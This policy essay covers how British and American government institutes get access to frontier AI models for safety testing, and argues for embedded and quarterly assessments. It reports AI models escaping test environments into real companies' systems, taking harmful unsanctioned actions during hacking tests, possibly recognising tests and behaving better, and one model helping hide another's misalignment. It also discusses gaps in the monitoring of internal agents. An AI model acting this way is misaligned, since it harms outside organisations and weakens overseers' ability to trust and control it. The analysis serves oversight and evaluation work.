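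OpenAI, at least, has given the institute substantial access since then. On 1 December UK AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, an option ordinary customers don't have. The tests used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute doesn't say whether it had GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did. It tested only OpenAI's models and expects to test other companies' later, so the results don't show whether Anthropic has started sharing again.

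### What a late test costs

A developer can change its safeguards before launch, and Ticong points out that UK AISI misses this period if it gets a model afterwards. In June the institute had only a "compressed testing window", as it described it, with the launch version of Fable 5. The security news site SC Media reported that the institute still found ways around some of the safeguards but couldn't get the model to complete a long attack. Developers can still fix weaknesses that testers find after launch, but by then attackers can look for them too.

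The institute still had some access in September through Fable 5.1, which anyone could use. Anthropic explains that Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. British testers could therefore study the safeguards as ordinary customers, but they couldn't easily learn what the model would do without them.

The order of access matters most when there is little time before public release. Heron, the imaginary model, is due for general release on 30 April 2027. If American agencies had exclusive access for the full 30 days and UK AISI then got the model along with the trusted partners on 31 March, the institute would have 22 working days before the public launch. That is slightly more than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues set as a minimum, so Britain would lose very little by going second. Real launches have moved faster. OpenAI left 13 days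 between the limited and general releases of GPT-5.6, only nine of them working days. In that time UK AISI could run its automated tests but probably not the expert tests that should follow a worrying result. If a developer skipped the limited release, the institute would have no time to test the model before the public launch.

Other countries would lose out too, because most can't test a frontier model themselves and depend on what the American and British institutes publish. CAISI's published assessments this summer were of Chinese models, with American ones included mainly for comparison. UK AISI has published much more about what American models can do. Four days after Politico's report, for instance, it published the finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, 2026). A ministry in a small country could read that for free, but it can't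 read the NSA's classified results.

### Who obtained Mythos

The first Mythos model alarmed governments that had no way to examine it. Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about it, and Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called it "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers". Most of them had to rely on what Anthropic and a few others had reported.

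Britain got the best access, with UK AISI testing both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 despite having no legal right to either. The European Union got much less, even though it was about to gain a legal power to demand access. Its AI Office still had no access in May. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later when the Commerce Department banned access by foreign nationals. The controls ended on 30 June. Chatham House presumed that the EU would get its access back but did not report that it had.

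Britain, with a skilled testing team and a record of useful work, was more successful at getting access than Brussels was with the prospect of legal powers. It helped that Anthropic benefited from British testing, since the institute had been finding weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards for at least a year. The September request showed that such an arrangement is fragile, because Britain had no contract or law to rely on when the White House objected.

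The G7 (the United States, Japan, Canada, Britain and three EU countries) also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. Chatham House mentions attempts to renegotiate the scheme but no agreement. It worries that the scheme would widen the cybersecurity gap between members and other countries. That seems likely, though a scheme with published conditions for joining would still be better than separate deals.

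At first Anthropic alone decided which foreign governments got access, but by July the US government was deciding too. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described the administration as blocking allies from the most powerful models while criticising Europe for not having a stronger AI industry. The British defence think tank RUSI complains in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that developers set access rules ad hoc for different groups, and sees the export controls as a government taking back some of that control. A country that is neither the US nor a customer the developer particularly wants is in much the same position whether the developer or the US government makes these ad hoc decisions.

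### Testing at home first

The US official's argument about securing American systems is serious. A model like Mythos can find flaws faster than anyone can repair them. Until they are repaired, any organisation with the model could find the same flaws and use them, or have its findings stolen. Most voters would probably expect their government to protect the country's own hospitals and power stations first.

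British and American hospitals run much of the same software, and when its maker fixes a flaw, both can install the fix. The US government has to protect the list of unrepaired flaws, but UK AISI can find out how dangerous a model is without producing such a list, because its cyber ranges are imitation networks. The White House could still let the institute test a new model while asking it to keep the model away from real software for the first month. The July incident is a reason to be strict about this. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model targeted a real project.

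Secrecy is a somewhat weaker argument against adding testers. Each extra group means more people who know about an unreleased model and more passwords that someone could steal, but the weights can stay on the developer's servers. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, such a country could steal a model directly from the company, without going through the testers. Irving was criticising the companies' security rather than arguing for British access, so his past job at UK AISI is less reason to suspect bias.

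Another motive for restricting access is the wish to control an American technology. Washington can use access to frontier models to influence its allies, and it has less to bargain with later if it grants access early and without conditions. But Just Security argues that American strength depends partly on whether allied governments adopt American technology standards. An ally that can't check a model, or can't be sure of keeping it, has a reason to look for alternatives, and Chatham House notes that some countries already prefer China's open-source models. Britain seems unlikely to switch to Chinese models because it had to wait a month for Mythos, but it might if the Commerce Department repeatedly cut off its banks' access without warning. Nationality is also a crude test of which government gets access first, since a developer can have ties to more than one country, as Google DeepMind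 does with its American owner and London headquarters.

### Sharing early

Governments that want models early argue that a second group of testers catches mistakes. This could matter when interpreting Anthropic's own figures. In the company's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise that they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models are recognising tests, the improvement might disappear in real use, but officials who saw only Anthropic's figures might conclude that its training was working.

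CAISI already provides an independent check, as the White House could point out, but it has a much smaller budget than UK AISI and belongs to a department that promotes the industry it tests. A British team has different tasks, different superiors and less reason to worry about embarrassing an American company, though the British government isn't entirely disinterested either, because it wants investment from these companies.

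Britain can also offer expertise. UK AISI built its recent cyber ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on defending their networks. American officials could use this expertise without sending the model to London, by inviting British staff to Washington or running British tests themselves. That would work for scoring a model on a range, but less well for attacking safeguards, because testers use each answer to decide what to try next and need access to the model for days.

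### Arrangements that could serve both

Joint testing comes closest to giving each side what it wants, because American agencies would see a new model no later than anyone else and British specialists could work on it at the same time. The two institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 raised little political difficulty because neither government had a leading domestic company to protect, but the White House can still easily end cooperation on an unreleased American model.

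A second possibility is for one government to rely on another's test results, as American and European regulators do with each other's inspections of drug factories. Jack Clark proposed roughly this in Bangkok when he suggested that many countries accept a single test. The two institutes got similar results for GLM-5.2, which is somewhat encouraging. However, European inspectors can read the American rules for drug factories, while nobody outside the US government can read the NSA's benchmark, so an ally that relied on it would have to accept the results without seeing the test. No government appears to have formally agreed to accept another's tests of a frontier model, although many officials presumably do so informally when they read the results.

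Governments can also share a summary of test results without sharing the model. UK AISI already does this in public. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A confidential version could reach twenty governments on the same day, weeks before launch, and name the kinds of software most at risk. It isn't publicly known whether any government sends such summaries to its allies. But recipients can't run another test if the summary leaves out what they need. The AI Office was in this position with Mythos in May.

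The White House would give up almost nothing by setting a deadline for American agencies. The official asked for them to go first but, as far as anyone has reported, set no limit on how long they could take. If they had 30 days with a model and UK AISI got it on day 31, American agencies would keep their head start and British testers could plan their work. However, developers would have to leave enough time for both before general release, and a company racing a competitor may not want to.

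China is outside all of these arrangements. Chatham House warned in July that the race between the United States and China made agreement on safety hard, despite promising signs of future talks. In September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Neither is known to give either government access to the other country's unreleased models. The channel could let one side warn the other that an AI agent had escaped control or attacked a foreign network, but the side receiving the warning would have to trust it.

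## What does a government need in order to understand what it is shown?

A government has to take a test score or a warning about a model on trust unless someone on its own staff can judge it. Britain and the United States both employ such people, but Britain has spent far more on them.

### Staff, money and computers

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It has about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, a June 2026 advertisement for its next director. The institute offers technical recruits up to £145,000. At that level, nearly half the pay is a special allowance on top of the basic salary, according to another of its job advertisements, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*.

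CAISI's budget and staffing are less clear. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST lists a base of $11 million for the centre and asks Congress for another $16 million and 34 posts. Those sums add up to $27 million, but *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation that June by Gates and Szakal (2026), puts the new total at $28 million. Neither document gives the centre's current headcount. NIST lists 93 posts for all its work on AI, so CAISI must have fewer. The extra money doesn't seem to have arrived, since ABC News still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year in November.

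| | CAISI (now CAISSI) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| **Yearly budget** | $11 million; $27 million requested for 2027 | £66 million |
| **Staff** | Fewer than 93; 34 more requested | About 200, over 100 of them technical |
| **Computing power** | No separate figure in NIST's request | Priority access to facilities worth over £1.5 billion |
| **Technical pay** | $143,913 to $169,279 for the new posts | £65,000 to £145,000 |
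| **Work done** | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models tested |

The last British figure comes from the 2025 to 2026 annual report of DSIT, the science and technology ministry that houses the institute.

UK AISI and CAISI both have a lot to test. Neil Chilson counted six new models in three months, a rate of about 24 a year. If UK AISI gave each one two weeks of automated tests and two more of expert follow-up, it would need 96 weeks of testing a year, which means testing roughly two models at a time. The actual total can be lower because only worrying results call for the follow-up. NIST expects CAISI to publish four reports a year on frontier models with its present budget, enough to cover one in six of those 24 models, and eight with the increase, enough to cover one in three.

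Too little computing power can also distort test results. In July UK AISI warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). In UK AISI's own test, for example, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A poorly funded tester will therefore tend to report that models are safer than they are. NIST's $16 million request includes about $1.8 million for equipment but doesn't show how much of the rest would pay for computing.

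### From a score to a decision

Suppose evaluators find that a new model can take over a practice company network in six attempts out of ten, as a version of Mythos did in May. Before a minister can do much with that result, somebody has to work out which real organisations have networks as weak as the practice one, how soon criminals could get a model as good, and who can do something about it.

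UK AISI's director is largely responsible for giving ministers advice that is "accessible and decision-ready". The director runs the institute jointly with a chief research officer, who is responsible for the science. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, so a finding can reach the prime minister through one person who understands it.

The United States has more people in this role and less agreement about who is in charge. The June order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA joint responsibility for classified testing, while CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026),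 which relays a report in The Information. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under the two men, and a White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. The science office is small, with an estimated 33 full-time posts and a budget of $8 million (House Science Committee, 2026).

If a model finds a flaw in real software, its maker normally has to write the patch. CISA can then press federal agencies and the operators of power and water systems to install it. The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks, and the Treasury can contact the banks. The June order set up a clearinghouse in which AI developers and infrastructure operators are supposed to find and patch flaws together.

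These steps took very different amounts of time in 2025 and 2026, and the delays were longest for the people who had to change the most computers. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within a day, and the Treasury met the banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. But agencies' chief information officers waited a month for a briefing, and CISA was scanning code with the model only by July.

CISA is poorly equipped to work faster. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the administration, reports in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the administration has cut CISA's staff, proposed cutting its budget, and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. More early access won't help much if CISA can't pass on what the testers learn.

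Officials may also disagree with the developer about how serious a finding is. The Brennan Center points out that outsiders don't know what happens if the 30 days run out before the two sides agree or before the government finishes its tests.

The December warnings about encryption took a more direct path because the NSA could understand the mathematics and had the authority to issue the advice, so nobody had to translate the finding for another agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since summer about unexpectedly fast progress in the mathematics behind codebreaking. The companies had not broken modern encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, though it is unclear whether all of them did,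 and in early December the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade. Even so, months passed between the first conversations and the public warning.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article. The officials included Cairncross, and the Journal linked the instruction to worries that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing the results within the government. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans. No written order is publicly known.

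Cairncross doesn't run the Commerce Department, but if Lutnick had already asked him to help manage CAISI, he may have given the instruction as one of its managers. That would explain why no formal order was needed.

CAISI still published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the pause either had exceptions or didn't last. The most likely explanation seems to be an exception for Chinese models, because both reports were about Chinese models and CAISI appears to have published no assessment devoted to an American one since June. But the pause can't have barred all results for American models, since the GLM-5.2 report includes scores for Mythos Preview and two other American models.

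The centre then stopped publishing its reports. Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News, which in November described the centre as no longer publishing its research. The draft guidance the centre released later that month is useful on methods but doesn't include results for particular models.

The halt also conflicts with the centre's budget request, which uses published reports as its measure of success and sets aside $5 million of the proposed increase for research and publishing evaluations.

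Secrecy about results affects people inside the government as well as outside it. A hospital regulator or a state emergency office has no obvious way into classified meetings and may end up relying on a third-hand version of a company's account, as California's emergency office did with Mythos. Businesses also lose a source of advice about what to install. In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised CAISI for warning companies about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that publishing findings also helps future researchers. Legislators need published findings too, to judge whether the administration responded sensibly to what its testers found.

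Some results need to stay secret. A report that explained which steps a model got right in making a pathogen would be dangerous, and UK AISI has held back such findings. But it publishes scores and general conclusions about American models, and no one has shown that this helps attackers. CAISI could do the same, but the administration has become more guarded. It agreed in September to give documents about the testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the freedom of information law, but then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

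### Testers with other jobs

The NSA tests models for danger and also wants to use them. In August, its deputy director asked for access to all of them. *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the agency's cybersecurity chief thought AI could speed up work that takes days or weeks. If the agency's testers discover that a model can exploit a flaw in a common program, the staff who defend networks will want the program's maker told at once, while those who spy on foreign networks may want the flaw left open for a while. The NSA could also gain from a long testing period, during which it would have a tool that its adversaries lack.

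The NSA's conduct over encryption counts against the most cynical version of this worry. The agency breaks codes, so it benefits when other people's codes are weak, yet it told everyone to strengthen theirs, sooner than even the companies expected. But it knew of the danger for months while most of the organisations at risk did not. VandeHei also writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, without naming any, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". If that is accurate, one agency uses the models, tests them and helps decide whether they are released, and outsiders can't tell which of these interests prevailed in a given case.

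CAISI has a commercial conflict of interest. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of work for the centre, including spreading the use of AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. The centre's official mission also includes helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. An official with these duties might hesitate to tell foreign customers that the leading American model has weak safeguards.

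There is little sign that this has biased CAISI's scores. UK AISI's results for GLM-5.2 were similar, and CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows that the centre looks hard for flaws in American products. It is more plausible that CAISI is biased in what it publishes. A series of reports whose main subject is always a Chinese model would make American models look better even if every number were correct.

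Moving the centre's leaders to the White House brings them closer to the people who make decisions, and ABC News reports that some supporters hope it will also bring more money. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings to please the industry. Both could happen. Testers can limit that risk without losing their access to the president if they write down their conclusions before the White House sees them and keep a copy that Congress can read.

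The best argument for using the NSA is that nobody else can do the work. VandeHei writes that it is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack top models and handle an encryption crisis. Budd, who wants CAISI to publish, also calls the NSA's expertise "critical". This argument is very probably right about codebreaking, but the NSA's advantage in hacking generally reflects how the United States has chosen to spend its money more than what a civilian body could do. UK AISI is part of a science ministry and has tested many of the strongest models, though it does draw on the intelligence world and has had an interim director from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

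The United States used a similar arrangement in 2024, when NSA and CISA specialists helped the American institute test o1. Lending experts to a civilian tester lets the government use their knowledge without giving their agency sole say over what the results mean. Using federally funded research centres as assessors would also do this.

### Learning between releases

A government that waits to learn about AI until a company announces a dangerous model has started too late, so it has to do much of the work between releases. Britain offers the clearest evidence on hiring. UK AISI has assembled what it calls the largest government technical team in its field by paying allowances well above the normal salary scale and sponsoring recruits through security clearance. It also takes some people on secondment, so experts can work for the government without permanently leaving their university or company.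 Clearance still limits whom it can hire, because applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years, which will exclude many people who work at American developers.

Money alone wouldn't solve CAISI's problems. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that officials pushed out CAISI's director, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall took over and resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now does both jobs. UK AISI expects its next director to stay at least three years. A good researcher choosing between the two institutes might reasonably care more about stable leadership than about pay. Governments also need rules on shares and future jobs for people they hire from developers, since a tester who hopes to return to a company may not want to embarrass it.

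Legislators have mostly heard about models after something happened, as they did with Mythos in Washington and Brussels. A short closed briefing every three months, with the same measurements each time, would let members notice changes and ask better questions. It would also suit the budget calendar, because a committee that votes on CISA's budget in the summer needs to understand the hacking results by the spring. No legislature seems to have tried this with frontier models, so its value is untested.

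Officials can learn things by using models themselves that a company briefing would convey poorly. CISA's staff have scanned government code with Mythos, so they presumably have some idea of how many of its reports are false alarms and how long each real flaw takes to repair. However, nobody has published a comparison of officials' judgement before and after such experience.

Continuous measurement, which Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021, has the best record of these methods. UK AISI had already been tracking models' hacking skills, so when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived in the spring, it could tell officials that both had beaten the trend without relying on Anthropic's word. The token limit that keeps results comparable over time understates what the newest models can do, so officials also need a second figure from a test with a much higher limit. They also need measurements often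 enough to see a trend, and four CAISI reports a year would be too few.

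## What does testing before release miss?

Governments mostly time their testing to a model's release, as with the American framework's 30-day period and UK AISI's pre-launch tests. METR, a non-profit evaluator, argued in January 2025 that such testing does not adequately manage AI risk, because models can be dangerous before the public gets them.

It still makes sense to test for misuse just before release, because criminals can use a model after launch, while only the company's staff and a few chosen partners can use it before. Officials can then learn of the risks while the developer can still strengthen the safeguards. But a thief can steal a model, or an AI agent can ignore its instructions, long before release.

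### Use inside the company

On 15 July 2026, only Anthropic's staff could use its most capable model. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it Model 2, and it was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. If a developer never plans to release such a model, the 30-day period in the American order never starts.

Internal models can also do more damage than public ones in some ways. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company's own AI agents may run with fewer safeguards than its public products. These agents may also have access to model weights and important code, and be able to start training runs. If a faulty model helps to train its successor, it may pass on its faults. Anthropic argues that some kinds of misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, are more likely to cause a catastrophe through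 the company's own use than through customers' use.

Developers can treat the start of internal use as a checkpoint. Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had limited staff use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train future ones. But these are the company's own decisions, and officials hear about them only if it tells them.

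### Changes after release

Suppose evaluators test Heron, the imaginary model, in March, when it can only answer questions. In June the developer lets it send email and run programs, and in August trains it further on writing code. Meanwhile, users find prompts that get better work out of it without any change by the developer. By September, the March results no longer describe the model people are using. Safeguards can also fail once more people try to break them. Amazon got around Fable's safeguards within days of launch, even though testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking them.

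Evaluators can test a model again after release, as the American agreements allow, but they need to know when. California requires a new public report when a developer deploys a substantially changed model, but ten small changes could together matter a great deal even if none is substantial on its own. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on which changes would trigger a new review, such as new tools, more computing power per answer or different monitoring. Many of these changes are visible only inside the company, so evaluators would depend on it to report them.

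### Open-weight models

Early access depends on a developer's cooperation, and the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models have no known agreement with American or British testers. The American framework also leaves out domestic open-weight models. Safety is limited by the most capable model whose safeguards an attacker can remove, and anyone with the skill can remove them from an open-weight model. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, put this slightly too strongly when he told Axios in June (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market", because a weak model without safeguards adds little danger.

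Testing a closed American model therefore can't keep similar abilities from attackers for very long. UK AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that holds, software owners have about half a year after a worrying test result to fix their systems, and delaying the closed model's release doesn't give them much longer. Early access is still useful because it shows officials what they may soon face from models they can't control.

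Governments can reduce this gap by using any delay between a model's launch and the publication of its weights to test it, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3. Developers of open models can also invite outside scrutiny. OpenAI, for instance, followed up on METR's recommendations about safety experiments for its open-weight model gpt-oss. But once the weights are public, evaluators can't track what every user does to them, and a test that reveals a danger can only help people prepare.

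### Many copies and many users

Testers mostly examine a model on its own. Suppose that after some bad economic news, a million people ask the same model whether to sell their shares, and it cautiously advises them all to sell. Each answer could be reasonable, and evaluators who read any one of the conversations would find nothing wrong with it, but a million people selling at once could cause a crash.

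Heavy use after release also exposes rare faults. If a model does something harmful once in a million conversations, evaluators who try 10,000 have about a 1% chance of seeing it. A product that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

Copies of a model can affect one another too. Developers use models to score other models during training, and Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has acknowledged that a scorer might help the model it scores hide misalignment. Evaluators can run many copies together in a simulation, but they can't reproduce a real market or population of users. After release, a developer can have AI models grade large numbers of real conversations, look for patterns and give a sample to human readers. There is less evidence of harm from this gap than from internal use, and the share-selling example is hypothetical.

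### The break-ins during tests

Several models broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 while their developers were testing them. In July, OpenAI's internal models escaped from a closed test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, and it later found a fourth. In August, news reports said that one of Meta's models had compromised another company's systems after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. Google has also confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests. *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) puts the number of companies at three.

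Anthropic has published the most detail about its own cases. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic blames its operational security and two faults in the models, which *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

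The fourth case shows most clearly what a test before release can miss. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system in January, the month before the model's release. Anthropic found out in August. It had already searched about 141,000 test records for such incidents, but that search missed a set of records that Anthropic noticed only while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and says it found no other case as serious. An official briefed on Opus 4.6 in February couldn't have learned about the break-in, because Anthropic didn't know about it yet.

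These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before its release. They are weaker evidence that a model would do so during ordinary work inside a company, because the testers had told the models to hack something and had switched off their cyber safeguards. The Medicare breach is more worrying because OpenAI's agent was only supposed to be researching medical spending.

Testing can also cause harm. In UK AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time, but no longer is. A government that wants to test more models without safeguards also needs better isolated test environments.

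### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could test the company's live systems, interview staff, attend meetings, and read incident reports and records of what AI agents have done. They could then compare the written rules with what people do in practice.

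The authors want these assessments to start with three areas:

- **Monitoring of internal agents.** Evaluators would check how much of the agents' work the company's monitoring covers, whether it catches harmful behaviour, and whether somebody reviews the warnings in time. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic goes unmonitored, but its main monitoring system was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.
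- **Security controls and permissions.** These limit what an agent can reach if monitoring fails. Evaluators would check whether agents have more access than their tasks require and whether they can get out of closed environments. The authors know of no embedded assessment that has tried this yet.
- **Model alignment.** Evaluators would examine versions saved during training as well as the finished model, because a worrying tendency can appear partway through and later become hard to see. While OpenAI was training o3, for example, the share of cases in which the model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Evaluators would also judge whether today's training methods are likely to work on more capable models.

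Their main reason is that the danger from an internal agent depends on the company around it as well as on the model. An outside tester who can only send requests to the model doesn't know which files the company's agents can open or who monitors those agents. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of its monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another within a day.

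Charnock and colleagues also expect evaluators already on site to investigate incidents faster, because they would know the systems and have the legal agreements in place. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, had to arrange access to OpenAI from scratch. They planned two days on site and needed six, and they couldn't question the model involved.

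The paper sets out seven design questions that a company and its evaluators should settle before they start:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **What do evaluators examine?** | Monitoring, security controls, alignment and other areas | At least monitoring, security controls and alignment |
| **How do they gather information?** | From systems, staff and documents | From all of these, with access equal to that of the company's own risk or alignment staff |
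| **How long do they stay?** | For a fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| **When do assessments happen?** | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents; scheduled reviews until that is possible |
| **What are the terms?** | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these beforehand |
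| **What does the public learn?** | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or the details | A detailed report at least every three months, with narrow limits on what the company can remove |
| **Who hears about serious problems?** | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; later also a government body, if the board fails to act |

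The last row matters most for officials. Under the starting arrangement, a government might learn about a serious problem only from the public report, up to three months later. Charnock and colleagues think direct reporting to governments may be hard to set up while assessments are voluntary, because companies could refuse to host assessments that include it. That is plausible, but when a problem threatens other people's computers, telling a board is a poor substitute for telling an agency that can warn the owners.

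### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic began building such an arrangement in the autumn. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). On 15 October it said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Amodei's November essay described all three as embedded evaluators. The METR team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

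Before METR got this access, it had reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

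The reviewers had read an internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who relied on the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. The reassurance also does not last long, because it depends on the models' limits. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by the time METR published its review on 20 October.

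Two weeks later, METR published a deeper assessment, this time of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had said publicly in August that the speed-up had not yet reached twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

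The public can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, which the company said could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions and to say that Anthropic had removed evidence behind them. This is much better than silence, but readers still have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Officials with security clearance could reasonably ask to see the full version.

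### Checks at fixed intervals

A simpler change would be to stop waiting for releases and instead "regularly (say, quarterly) assess the most capable models within each company", as Helen Toner suggested to Axios in June. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She argued that companies are under strong commercial pressure to launch fast, so anything they must do before release could easily be rushed. She also pointed out that unreleased models could leak to adversaries or be misused internally.

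METR tried something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed companies rather than particular models, and it designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of after public releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered questions about their internal use of AI and their monitoring, and let METR publish without their approval.

Quarterly checks would cover Model 2, which a release-based test could miss. They need not take more work, either. At the pace Neil Chilson counted in the spring, companies release about 24 models a year, which equals four assessments a year at each of six companies. But at the pace UK AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking task a model can handle would grow by more than 50% between quarterly checks. A company could also release a much stronger model the week after an assessment. And a company that knows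 the date can prepare for it, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous access.

Governments would do best to check models every quarter and also test before any launch that gives the public a large jump in ability. The quarterly checks would catch internal models and gradual changes, and would leave evaluators less to learn in the rush before a launch.

### Cost, security and closeness

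In-depth assessments are expensive. METR and Redwood Research spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on AI help to analyse the Hugging Face incident alone. Skilled people may be harder to find than money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) puts its staff at only about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic.

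Every evaluator with an employee's access is another person who could leak secrets or lose a password. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators on site can be safer than remote ones with the same access, because they use the company's own devices and don't need to take material away. That seems right, but a remote tester who can only send requests to a model sees far fewer secrets than either.

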